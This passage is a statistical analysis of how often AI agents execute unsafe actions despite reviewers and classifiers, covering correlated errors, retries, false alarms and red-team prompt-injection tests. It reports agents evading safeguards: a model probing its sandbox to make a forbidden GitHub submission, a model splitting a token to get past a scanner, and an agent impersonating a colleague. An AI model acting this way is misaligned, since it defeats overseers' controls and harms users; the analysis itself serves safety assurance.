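This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) applies it to chains of AI decisions whose errors may depend on each other in any way. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses it for agent pipelines, along with the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, which also show that P is at least the rate at the riskiest step. If all n steps have the same rate r, P lies between r and nr.

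That range can be very wide. The example in the first section averaged 1.9 executed unsafe actions per 10,000-step run. If the steps are independent, 85% of runs have at least one unsafe action. If the failures come in groups of forty, fewer than 5% do. If the failures are spread as evenly as possible, every run has one or two.

When nr is small, the exponential formula is close to the upper limit. At nr = 0.01, it gives 0.995%, compared with a limit of 1%. Dependence between steps can then make the true chance much lower than the formula suggests, but hardly any higher. A developer who wants at most a 1% chance over 100,000 steps can therefore divide 1% by 100,000 and require an average rate of one in ten million per step, without assuming independence. Li describes the same division for a three-stage pipeline, where a total risk of 10% leaves about 3.3% for each stage. If errors tend to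 occur together, the limit for each stage may be stricter than necessary.

The limit holds only if r is the true average over all the steps it is applied to. A rate measured on short runs may be wrong for long ones, because problems during a run can make it longer. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Suppose half of an agent's runs last 100 steps, with one executed unsafe action per 100,000 steps on average, and half last 10,000 steps, with one per 10,000. Multiplying the average of the two rates by the average run length gives 0.28 executed unsafe actions per run. The true average is 0.50, because almost all steps belong to the long runs. To calculate r correctly, each run's rate must be weighted by its number of steps.

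The true value of r is unknown, and tests provide only an upper limit on it with some level of confidence. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) shows how to combine such limits without assuming independence, by adding the limits and adding the chances that each one is wrong. For example, one test might show with 97.5% confidence that an unsafe action bypasses the check in at most 1% of runs. Another might show, also with 97.5% confidence, that the check allows an unsafe action in at most 2% of runs. Then at most 3% of runs contain either failure, with 95% confidence.

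The exponential formula needs more than an average. Wang and colleagues write the general formula using λ_t, the hazard at step t:

P = 1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_n).

This becomes 1 − (1 − r)^n only if every hazard equals r. When failures come in groups of forty, most of them follow an earlier failure in the same run, so the hazard of a first failure averages about one in 200,000, even though r is one in 5,300. Multiplying probabilities therefore requires the failure rate among runs that have had no failure so far.

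The evidence that agents fail at a constant rate is weak even for ordinary tasks. Ord found that a constant rate per minute of human working time fitted data from the research organisation METR fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, so a constant rate predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR measured 80% success at 15 minutes. Ord has since concluded that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data can't establish whether the rate is constant or declining, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant rate look like a declining one. This evidence all concerns failed tasks, so a constant rate of executed unsafe actions remains an assumption.

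### An example from OpenAI's snapshot

A rough estimate can start from the snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer and it denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say the ratios depend on how people use the agent and configure its sandbox. They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, which would mean between six and seven denials in 720. The snapshot may therefore show measured rates scaled to 10,000 actions rather than a count from one batch.

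Suppose all seven denials in 10,000 actions were correct and the reviewer catches 90.3% of unsafe requests, its recall on synthetic over-eager actions. The expected number of unsafe requests is then 7/0.903 = 7.75, of which about 0.75 got through. More generally, if the reviewer misses a fraction m of unsafe requests, d correct denials imply an expected dm/(1 − m) misses. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in the 10,000 actions is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. If only one of the seven denials was correct, the expected number of misses is about 0.11 and the chance of at least one is 10%.

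| Assumed miss rate m | Chance of a miss if all 7 denials were correct | Chance if 1 was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (planted instructions) | 5% | 0.7% |
| 9.7% (over-eager actions) | 53% | 10% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 99.9% | 63% |

A low number of denials alone is not evidence of safety. A reviewer that approved everything would deny nothing, and the formula would then give no information about how many unsafe actions got through.

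If all seven denials were correct, the agents requested an unsafe action about once in every 1,300 actions. This is close to the one in 1,200 from the audit by Rahman and colleagues, but the agreement may be a coincidence. If only one denial was correct, the rate would be one in 9,000.

The 53% also rests on assumptions that the snapshot can't confirm:

- The reviewer catches the same share of real unsafe requests as of synthetic ones.
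- Misses are independent. The average of 0.75 doesn't need this, but without it the chance of at least one miss could be anything up to 75%. An agent that rewords a refused request several times would create linked cases.
- The four agents that continued after a denial really did find a safe alternative.
- No unsafe action happened inside the sandbox, where 9,280 actions ran without review.

The last assumption may matter most. If one in 10,000 of the sandboxed actions were unsafe, that would add 0.93 executed unsafe actions, more than the reviewer's misses account for. The chance of at least one unsafe action being executed would rise from 53% to 81%.

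Over 100,000 actions with the same rates, the average number of misses would be 7.5 if all the denials were correct and 1.1 if one in seven was. The chance of at least one miss would be over 99.9% in the first case and about 66% in the second, still assuming independence and a harmless sandbox.

### False alarms also add up

If a check wrongly blocks a share f of safe actions, checking n safe actions produces nf false alarms on average, again whether or not the false alarms are independent. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, 1,000 such checks produce four false alarms on average. If false alarms are independent, 98% of runs with that many checks have at least one.

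If each false alarm ended the run, fewer than 2% of these runs would finish. But the agent keeps working after a refusal, so Anthropic says a false alarm leads to a single retry. In an attended session, false alarms also count towards the limit of twenty denials. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, they would reach that limit after 5,000 checks on average. With only the first stage of the classifier, which has a rate of 8.5%, they would reach it after about 235.

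The first stage also misses fewer unsafe actions, 6.6% compared with 17% for both stages together. Suppose every action goes through the classifier and one in 1,200 is unsafe. Over 10,000 actions, about eight are unsafe, and the two designs compare as follows:

| Design | Average misses | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 1.4 | 40 |
| First stage alone | 0.55 | 850 |

Using the first stage alone would therefore cause about 930 extra false alarms for each miss it prevents. If unsafe actions were ten times rarer, it would cause about 9,300. That makes a strict check hard to justify for all of an agent's work, but it may be worthwhile for the few actions that could destroy a production database.

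False alarms can stop an agent from finishing its work even when it is free to retry. *AgentGuard* (2026) added a guard to Claude Code and tested it on 100 tasks. The share of adversarial steps that the agent handled correctly rose from 25.0% to 62.7%, but completion of harmless work fell from 49% to 42%, and the over-refusal rate was 19.3%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off for agents that act through a physical or simulated body. The agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks without a guardrail, but only 45.15% with one that had a false alarm rate of 26.76%. Giving that guardrail a camera image lowered its false alarm rate to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%, but more attacks got through.

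The formula can also show when published figures don't match. According to Anthropic, about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a denial. If denials are independent and all of them are false alarms at a rate of 0.4%, a session has only about 26 checks. Sessions could be longer if Gusto's false alarm rate is lower or if a few sessions account for most of the denials.

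Checking fewer actions also reduces false alarms. OpenAI advises Codex users to let the sandbox cover common safe work instead of sending it all to the reviewer. Halving the number of checks halves the false alarms, if the remaining actions are as easy to judge. But coverage falls if the sandbox doesn't make the unchecked actions harmless.

### One run and many runs

An unsafe action that is unlikely for one user can be almost certain for a company with many runs. If an agent has a 1% chance of executing an unsafe action during a run of 100,000 steps, a company with 1,000 such runs should expect about ten affected runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that none is affected is about 0.004%.

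Dividing the same work into shorter runs doesn't change the average number of failures unless it also changes r. If r is one in a million, a single run of a million steps has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the work is split into 10,000 runs of 100 steps, each run has a 0.01% chance of a failure, but the chance of at least one across all the runs is still 63%. Shorter runs help if someone inspects the work between them, or if failures cluster and restarting interrupts the cluster.

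A company's runs may also fail together, because they often use the same agent, policy and version of the check. An update that weakens the check can affect all of them on the same day. The company might then go many months without a failure and have many in a single week, with the same long-term average as if the failures were evenly spread.

### From the number of misses to the harm they cause

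Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A rate per action and a rate per external change would differ by a factor of about fifty here, so r and n must refer to the same kind of step.

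Misses also differ greatly in harm. If an executed unsafe action of kind k happens at rate r_k per step and causes harm h_k on average, the average harm over n steps is

n Σ r_k h_k,

provided that the harms add up. This formula doesn't need independence either. A check that lets through ten overwritten scratch files can be much safer than one that lets through a single deletion of customer records. If three quarters of unsafe actions are irreversible, as in the audit by Rahman and colleagues, and a check misses both kinds equally often, a residual rate of one in 7,000 means an irreversible unsafe action about once in 9,400 steps.

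In comparing manual approval with auto mode, Anthropic graded harm from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Among sessions flagged by its safety pipeline, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These rates don't apply to all sessions, because the flagged ones were presumably more dangerous than usual. The grades also can't replace h_k, since ten actions graded 1 don't necessarily do as much damage as one graded 10. An estimate of average harm needs a unit that can be added up, such as money or hours of lost work.

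Even then, two misses may cause the same loss, for instance if both let through an action that deletes the only copy of the same file. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, covers the case where several failures can occur but only the largest resulting loss counts. The average loss is then at least the largest of the failures' separate averages and at most their sum. It can exceed the sum if the failures do more damage together than separately, as when one action exposes a password and a later one uses it.

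## When failures at different steps of a run are linked

A run is clean if no unsafe action executes in it. To stay clean for n steps, it must get through step 1, then through step 2 given a clean step 1, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives

P(clean run) = (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_n),

where λ_t is the hazard, the chance of a miss at step t in a run that is still clean. This holds however the steps depend on one another, because it only splits one probability into stages. When the hazards are small, the product is close to e^(−S), where S is their sum.

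The exponential formula in the previous section works only if every hazard equals the residual rate r. If misses tend to occur together, the runs that are still clean are safer than average, so the hazard is below r. What happens after a run's first miss affects the average number of misses but not the chance of a clean run.

The hazard can differ from r because some runs are riskier than others, the rate changes as a run gets longer, one error causes others, or agents retry after a denial.

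### Runs with different rates

Suppose 1% of runs have a residual rate of 0.01 per step, perhaps because the user's instructions are badly ambiguous, and the other 99% have a rate of zero. The average rate is 0.0001, so if misses were independent, 9.5% of 1,000-step runs would contain at least one. But only the bad runs can have a miss, and almost all of them do, so the true figure is about 1%. Each bad run contains about ten misses, so the average is 0.1 misses per run, the same as if they were independent.

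The hazard in this example starts at one in 10,000. After 100 steps it has fallen to one in 27,000, because 63% of the bad runs have had their first miss and no longer count towards it. After 500 steps it is about one in 1.5 million. No run's miss rate has changed, but someone who saw only these hazards might conclude that agents become more careful during a run. Zhao described the same effect for mixtures of easy and hard tasks.

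If the steps within each run are independent, differences in rate between runs can only make clean runs more common than the formula predicts. A run with rate R is clean with probability (1 − R)^n, which is a convex function of R (its graph bends upwards). The average of a convex function over several values is at least its value at their average (Jensen's inequality), so the share of clean runs is at least (1 − r)^n. For example, if half of all runs have a rate of zero and half have a rate of 0.0002, 43% of 10,000-step runs have a miss, while the formula predicts 63%.

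The error reverses if a developer estimates the rate from long runs and applies it to short ones, so the formula predicts too few misses. If 1% of 1,000-step runs have a miss, the formula implies a per-step rate of one in 100,000, which predicts a miss in 0.01% of ten-step runs. With the mixture above, the true share is almost 0.1%, because the bad runs start to fail immediately.

Differences between runs also affect how much a company gains by ending a run at its first miss. If 1% of runs are bad, this would reduce the average from 0.1 misses per run to 0.01, but only to 0.095 if every run had the same rate. Either way, something other than the check that allowed the action has to detect the miss.

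Data on ordinary task success show how much runs can differ. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. All three results were available for 2,286 combinations of model and task, and 24% of the attempts in these combinations succeeded. The right-hand column shows what would happen if every combination had the same 24% chance of success and the attempts were independent.

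| Result of three attempts | Observed | Predicted with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Some succeed, some fail | 22.5% | 54.2% |
| All fail | 65.0% | 44.5% |

Repeated attempts tend to share an outcome because some tasks are much harder than others and some models are much better. Unsafe actions might be distributed differently, but the stress test with ambiguous instructions suggests a similar pattern. Its end-to-end miss rate ranged from 53% for cancelling jobs to 93% for deleting stored files.

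### Rates that change during a run

Suppose r is 0.00001 for the first 1,000 steps and 0.0001 afterwards. A developer who tests only runs of 1,000 steps would predict a miss in about 10% of 10,000-step runs. The rates actually sum to 0.01 + 0.9 = 0.91, so 60% of those runs would have a miss. If the two rates were swapped, the developer would predict 63% and the true figure would be 17%.

The error here comes from extrapolating from short runs, not from the exponential formula, which also gives 60% with the true average rate of 0.000091. Developers can avoid this error by measuring the rate separately for early and late steps and adding up the results, but this requires some runs as long as those they want to predict.

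The failure rate per step could fall during a run because an agent does its riskiest work, such as installing software or setting up credentials, at the start. It could rise because the agent loses track of its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that the company withdrew from internal use after the model took unwanted actions. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The check can also get worse during a run, since Claude Code may drop a limit the user set when it condenses a long conversation, and a person who approves actions may pay less attention after hours of routine requests.

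In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of decline on a very simple task. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

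Part of that decline could come from earlier mistakes, so the researchers replaced the models' past answers with correct ones. Accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. Length alone therefore made these models less accurate, at least when they had to answer without reasoning first.

In records of real work, a change in the rate during a run is easy to confuse with a difference between runs, because late steps come only from long runs. An earlier example had equal numbers of 100-step runs, with one executed unsafe action per 100,000 steps, and 10,000-step runs, with one per 10,000. The average rate rises from one in 18,000 during the first 100 steps to one in 10,000 afterwards, although the rate within each run is constant. Comparing early and late steps of the same runs removes this effect.

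### Errors that lead to further errors

An agent that misreads a list of branches may act on that mistake for the rest of the run. Wang and colleagues describe this with a model in which a run is always clean, contaminated or failed. A contaminated run contains an error that has not yet caused a failure, such as a false belief about who owns a branch. For safety, "failed" can mean that the agent has executed an unsafe action.

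At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability a. A contaminated run recovers with probability g, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run stays failed. A contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability b/(b + g), so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly the agent notices and corrects its errors. In an invented example, Wang and colleagues set a = 0.03 and b = 0.05. Without recovery, about 11% of runs last 100 steps without failing. With g = 0.25, one contamination in six ends in failure, and about 64% of runs last 100 steps.

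The hazard in this model is b times the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. It starts at zero because every run starts clean, then rises, so extrapolating from short tests at a constant hazard underestimates failures in long runs. Without recovery, 5.5% of runs fail within ten steps. Extrapolating from that figure gives 43% after 100 steps, but the model gives 89%. With g = 0.25, the same extrapolation gives 28% and the model gives 36%. Fast recovery brings the hazard close to constant.

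A real agent usually keeps working after a miss, so a contaminated run can contain many. Suppose that a run becomes contaminated once in 100,000 steps, never recovers, and from then on executes an unsafe action once in 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the average is 4.8 misses per run. Two developers who both assume independence could make opposite errors about the same agent:

| Method | Chance of at least one miss in 10,000 steps |
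|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the share of 100-step runs with a miss | 3.6% |
| True value | 9.4% |
| Using the average number of misses in 10,000-step runs | 99% |

Short runs end before most of the damage occurs, while the average for long runs includes dozens of misses that follow a single contamination. A contaminating error can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether the rate was measured on short or long runs.

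If each restart removed the contamination, restarting the agent every 100 steps would reduce the average number of misses over the same 10,000 steps in this example from 4.8 to 0.05. Lee estimates a smaller benefit for ordinary tasks, where taking the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual approach and restarting them three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

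But a restart may bring the error back. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems. According to the annotations, restoring the agents to their state before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated the error.

### Evidence that errors follow errors

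Rahman and colleagues give the largest figures. In their audit, they counted a step as an error if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. After a correct step, the next step was an error 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After an error, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%.

Such a jump doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Suppose that 12% of software runs involve tasks so hard that the agent gets 40% of steps wrong at random, and that the other runs contain no errors. A step after an error is then always in a hard run, so it is wrong 40% of the time, while a step after a correct one is wrong 3% of the time. These rates match the observed figures, even though no step influences another in this example. About half of the software runs in the published benchmark contain a mistake, so the real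 mixture must be less extreme, and task difficulty probably explains only part of the jump.

Systems that predict whether a run will fail have the same problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that several have been scored on runs of many tasks pooled together, so a good score may show only that the system recognises hard tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, who cite this paper, the predictors did little better than chance early in a run when all runs were of the same task.

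Lee removed differences in difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, he listed the tools that most of the successful runs by other model families had used. After a call to a tool outside this list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee interprets this as each deviation causing the next. However, using an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake. Runs of the same model on the same task can follow different plans, and a plan may require the same unusual tool several times in a row, for instance to read a long document page by page.

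The best evidence that earlier errors cause later ones comes from the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, who inserted errors into the history. As they raised the share of wrong answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 kept falling. The turns were equally hard, so task difficulty can't explain the drop. A model that inherited a wrong total was still marked correct if it added the new number correctly. The models, including larger ones, seem to have continued a pattern of mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

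Many current agents reason in this way, so they may be less prone to copying their own mistakes. But reasoning may not help when an error has changed the agent's surroundings or beliefs. If an agent has mistakenly deleted a package or concluded that a directory is unused, careful reasoning from that point can still lead to another error.

How often agents recover from a mistake depends on the feedback they get. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake. Software agents often overlooked their mistakes, but a failing test or an error message helped them correct course, and they solved 72% of tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Unsafe actions may produce even less useful feedback, since deleting a colleague's branch, for example, doesn't make any test fail.

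Agents also ignore feedback. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a message or observation contradicted the mistake during the run, but agents used this evidence in only 7 of those 68. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool detected a problem, but none of the responses fully removed the error. These numbers can't serve as estimates of the recovery rate g, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent made an error, recovered and succeeded.

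Contaminated runs can also be hard to recognise from the outside. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent's last five tool calls become unusually disorganised. On the longest tasks, the two highest-scoring models also had the most meltdowns, in 19% and 13% of runs. The measure doesn't seem to separate good runs from bad ones, though the researchers had not yet checked it against human labels.

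All of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured whether an unsafe action becomes more likely after such a mistake. The audit by Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, which is too few to settle the question, though many of them occurred late in long runs.

### Retries after a denial

If a check misses 10% of unsafe actions and its verdict is independent each time, an agent that tries an unsafe action three times gets it through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With twenty tries, the probability is 88%. If the check always repeats its verdict on the same action, the probability stays at 10% however many times the agent tries.

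Most real checks probably lie between these cases. For example, a check might always allow 5% of unsafe actions and have a 5.3% chance of allowing each of the others on each try. It still misses 10% of first attempts, but the chance that an unsafe action gets through at least once rises to 19% over three tries and 68% over twenty.

The agent may also give up. Let s be the probability that it tries again after a denial. With fresh verdicts, the probability W that the action eventually executes satisfies W = m + (1 − m)sW, because the agent either succeeds at once or is back where it started. Solving for W gives

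W = m / (1 − s(1 − m)).

For m = 10%, W is 18% if the agent retries after half of its denials, and 53% if it retries after 90%.

Retries would raise the earlier estimate of one executed unsafe action per 7,000 steps, which assumed that the check misses 17% of unsafe actions and that agents don't retry denied ones. If agents retry after half of their denials and the check judges each attempt independently, the rate becomes one in 4,100. If they retry after 90%, it becomes one in 1,800. The formula r = qM still holds, but q has to include retries, so developers should measure q with the check switched on.

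Agents differ in how persistent they are. In the snapshot of Codex use, the agent responded to each of the seven denials by taking a safer approach or asking the user a question. The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew often kept trying when it reached a limit of its sandbox, whereas earlier models stopped. In one test, the user had told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and made the submission.

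Even if a check always gives the same verdict on the same action, an agent can still change the action. In another case at OpenAI, a scanner blocked a command because it contained an authentication token, a secret string that gives access to a system. The scanner would presumably have blocked that command every time. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the command ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

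An agent that learns from each refusal gets past the check more often than the formula for fresh verdicts predicts. If its chance of success were 10% on the first attempt, 20% on the second and 30% on the third, it would get through within three attempts about 50% of the time, compared with 27% if the chance stayed at 10%. Limits on the number of denials reduce this risk only if they stop the agent.

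If the check wrongly approves a command, storing that verdict repeats the mistake whenever the command is proposed again. Suppose an automated job proposes the same unsafe command in 100 separate runs. With fresh verdicts and m = 10%, about ten of these commands execute, and at least one almost certainly does. With a stored verdict, there is a 90% chance that none executes and a 10% chance that all 100 do. A developer could store only denials, so that a refused command stays refused, but the check would still have to detect when a new command serves the same purpose as a refused one.

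### A claim that correlated errors make clean runs rarer

Khanal and colleagues argue that errors are positively correlated because "a confused agent tends to stay confused", and that this makes long tasks fail more often than independence predicts. In an appendix, they try to prove it. They consider T steps that each fail with probability ε. The covariance of two failures is the probability that both occur minus the value ε² expected under independence, and they write it as ρε². The variance of the number of failures is then

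Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε²,

which grows with the square of T when ρ is positive. From this they conclude that

P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2).

The variance is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Two steps are enough to show this. Let each fail with probability 0.1 and let the covariance be 0.05, so that ρ is 5:

| Outcome | Independent | Covariance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
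| Neither step fails | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Exactly one fails | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Both fail | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The claimed ceiling on the share of clean runs is exp(−0.2 − 0.05) = 0.78, but 86% of runs are clean. By Boole's inequality, at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 20% of runs contain a failure, so at least 80% are clean, which is above the claimed ceiling whatever the dependence between failures.

If the variance is larger but the average is the same, more runs have many failures, so other runs must have fewer. The probability that no step fails is one, minus the probabilities of single failures, plus the probabilities of pairs, minus those of triples, and so on. Positive covariance increases the pair terms, which should be added, but the claimed ceiling has a sign error and subtracts them. With a plus sign, the formula gives exp(−0.2 + 0.05) = 0.861, close to the true 0.86. This corrected formula is an approximation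 for small cases like this one, not a new ceiling.

With three or more steps, clean runs can be rarer than under independence even if failures at every pair of steps have positive covariance. Suppose that three steps each fail 10% of the time, that all three fail together in 1.1% of runs, and that exactly two never fail together. Every pair then fails together in 1.1% of runs, slightly more than the 1% under independence. But 72.2% of runs are clean, compared with 72.9% under independence, because the third step fails about 11% of the time after two clean steps, more than its overall rate of 10%.

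If a clean history never makes the next step more likely to fail than it is on average, each hazard λ_t is at most the average failure rate at step t. The chance of a run with no failures, which is the product of the terms (1 − λ_t), is then at least as high as independence predicts. An agent that stays confused once it is confused meets this condition, because a clean history is evidence that it isn't confused.

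Elsewhere in the paper, Khanal and colleagues claim that the probability of failure grows at least in proportion to εe^(ρT). A probability can't keep growing exponentially, because it can't exceed one. With ε = 0.001, ρ = 0.1 and T = 100, the expression is 22, but Boole's inequality limits the probability of failure to 0.1.

The intuition behind the claim can still be right if the rate comes from short runs. A hidden error can raise the hazard at later steps, as in the three-state model, and so can a decline in reliability as the run gets longer. Long runs then fail more often than the short-run rate predicts. But it isn't enough for visible failures to make later failures more likely. Suppose the first step fails 10% of the time, and the second fails 10% of the time after a success and 60% after a failure. The share of runs with no failures is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, the same as if each step failed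 independently 10% of the time.

Khanal and colleagues report that failures grow faster than independence predicts for most of their ten models, but the paper's data don't clearly show this. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. A constant failure rate per step would produce this drop if the longest tasks needed about 2.4 times as many steps as the shortest. In the paper's software examples, a short task takes 4 to 6 steps, and a task in the second-longest category takes 15 to 25. For tasks like these, a constant rate would predict a larger drop than the average one. However, some long document tasks need only 4 to 8 tool calls, so the time a person needs is a poor guide to the number of steps.

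Correlation also makes failure more common if a run can recover from one error but not several. In the two-step example, both steps fail in 6% of runs when the errors are correlated and in 1% when they are independent, so an agent that can repair only one error fails six times as often when they are correlated. Many ordinary tasks are probably like this, because an agent can fix a single bug. The same is true of some unsafe actions. A company may be able to restore one overwritten file from a backup but not recover from forty misses in the same run, so clustering would increase its risk of serious damage. But if a single miss is enough to delete the only copy of a database, clustering reduces the share of runs in which that happens, for the same average number of misses.

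## What can be concluded from tests with few or no failures

Suppose an agent takes a million steps under a check and nobody finds an executed unsafe action. The simplest estimate of the residual rate r is then zero, but an agent with a rate of one in a million would also have a clean test of this length 37% of the time. A clean test can rule out only rates that would have made a clean result unlikely.

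### The rule of three

If steps are independent, a test of N steps is clean with probability (1 − r)^N, or about e^(−rN). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives

r = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N.

By the rule of three, if a test of n independent steps produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per step. A million steps without a failure therefore give a bound of three in a million. Keeping the chance of an executed unsafe action to 1% over 100,000 steps requires a rate of one in ten million. Showing that rate takes 30 million steps without a failure, or 3,000 runs of 10,000 steps.

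The 95% confidence level means that software with a failure rate above the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It doesn't mean that software that has passed is 95% likely to have a failure rate within the bound. If 99 checks in 100 had a failure rate just above the bound and the other one were perfect, about five of those 99 would pass every test, as would the perfect one, so about 83% of the checks that passed would have a failure rate above the bound.

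The test also rejects most systems that only just meet the target. An agent with a rate of exactly one in ten million has a 5% chance of 30 million clean steps. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a rate of about one in 285 million. A test that tolerates a few failures is less harsh, but it has to be longer:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound on r | Steps needed to show one in ten million |
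|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / N | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / N | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / N | 63 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / N | 78 million |

In most of those steps, the agent proposes nothing unsafe, so they provide no information about the check. At one unsafe proposal in 1,200 steps, 30 million steps contain about 25,000 unsafe actions. A developer who already knows that rate could give the check 25,000 unsafe actions directly and learn as much about r from a test with no failures. But the test actions would have to resemble the agent's own and include those that bypass the check. Anthropic had 52 real examples of unsafe actions when it launched auto mode.

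The bound also depends on how many of the misses reviewers recognize. If they recognize only a share s, a test with no reported miss gives a bound of 3/(sN) instead of 3/N. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, a pattern search overlooked 77% of the unsafe actions. With s = 0.23, the bound would be more than four times as high.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against planted instructions. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

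If all 720 attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/720, or 0.42%. If the ten repeats of a scenario always give the same result, there are really only 72 tests, and the bound is 4.1%. The truth depends on ρ, the correlation between two repeats of the same scenario. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average of ten repeats has a variance of

p(1 − p)(1 + 9ρ) / 10,

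compared with p(1 − p)/10 for independent attempts. The repeats therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and the effective sample size of the whole test is

720 / (1 + 9ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Even a small correlation of ρ = 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to just over half the number of attempts. Running each scenario a hundred times would help very little, and much less than adding new scenarios, because repetition cannot raise the effective sample size above 72/ρ, which is 720 at ρ = 0.1.

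For a clean test, the formula is slightly too cautious because it matches the variance of the result, not the chance of seeing no successes. Suppose attempts succeed half the time in some scenarios and never in the rest, so that ρ is about 0.5. Ten attempts at a vulnerable scenario would almost certainly produce at least one success. A clean test then means that at most 4.1% of scenarios are vulnerable, so the success rate is at most 2.0%, compared with 2.3% in the table.

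A clean test gives no information about ρ, but a test with some successes could. In the same evaluation, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Auto-review. These successes could be spread over 42 scenarios or concentrated in as few as five. If they came from five, and each product were equally likely to be the one that fails in such a scenario, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of Codex being the one that fails in all five. That result would still favour auto mode, but much less strongly than 42 independent successes against Codex and none against auto mode.

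The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted almost every attack without help. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if three models faced 720 each. If auto mode had prevented nothing, there would still have been a 14% chance of no successes, assuming independent attempts. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded 19.03% of the time, so Auto-review had many more attacks to stop.

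### Attacks that the test did not include

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will face. Suppose that a share w of real attacks are of a kind absent from the test, and that the test gives a bound b for the other kinds. The test doesn't limit the success rate of the absent kind, which could be 100%, so the overall rate could be as high as

(1 − w)b + w.

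With b = 0.42% and w = 1%, this is 1.4%. More repeats or more scenarios of the same kinds would reduce b but leave w unchanged.

An attacker can also choose w. The attacks in the evaluation had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that was not in the results. Someone who can try attacks on the current product will keep the ones that work, and these may look nothing like the 72 scenarios. The tested setup also differed from what many people use, because Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

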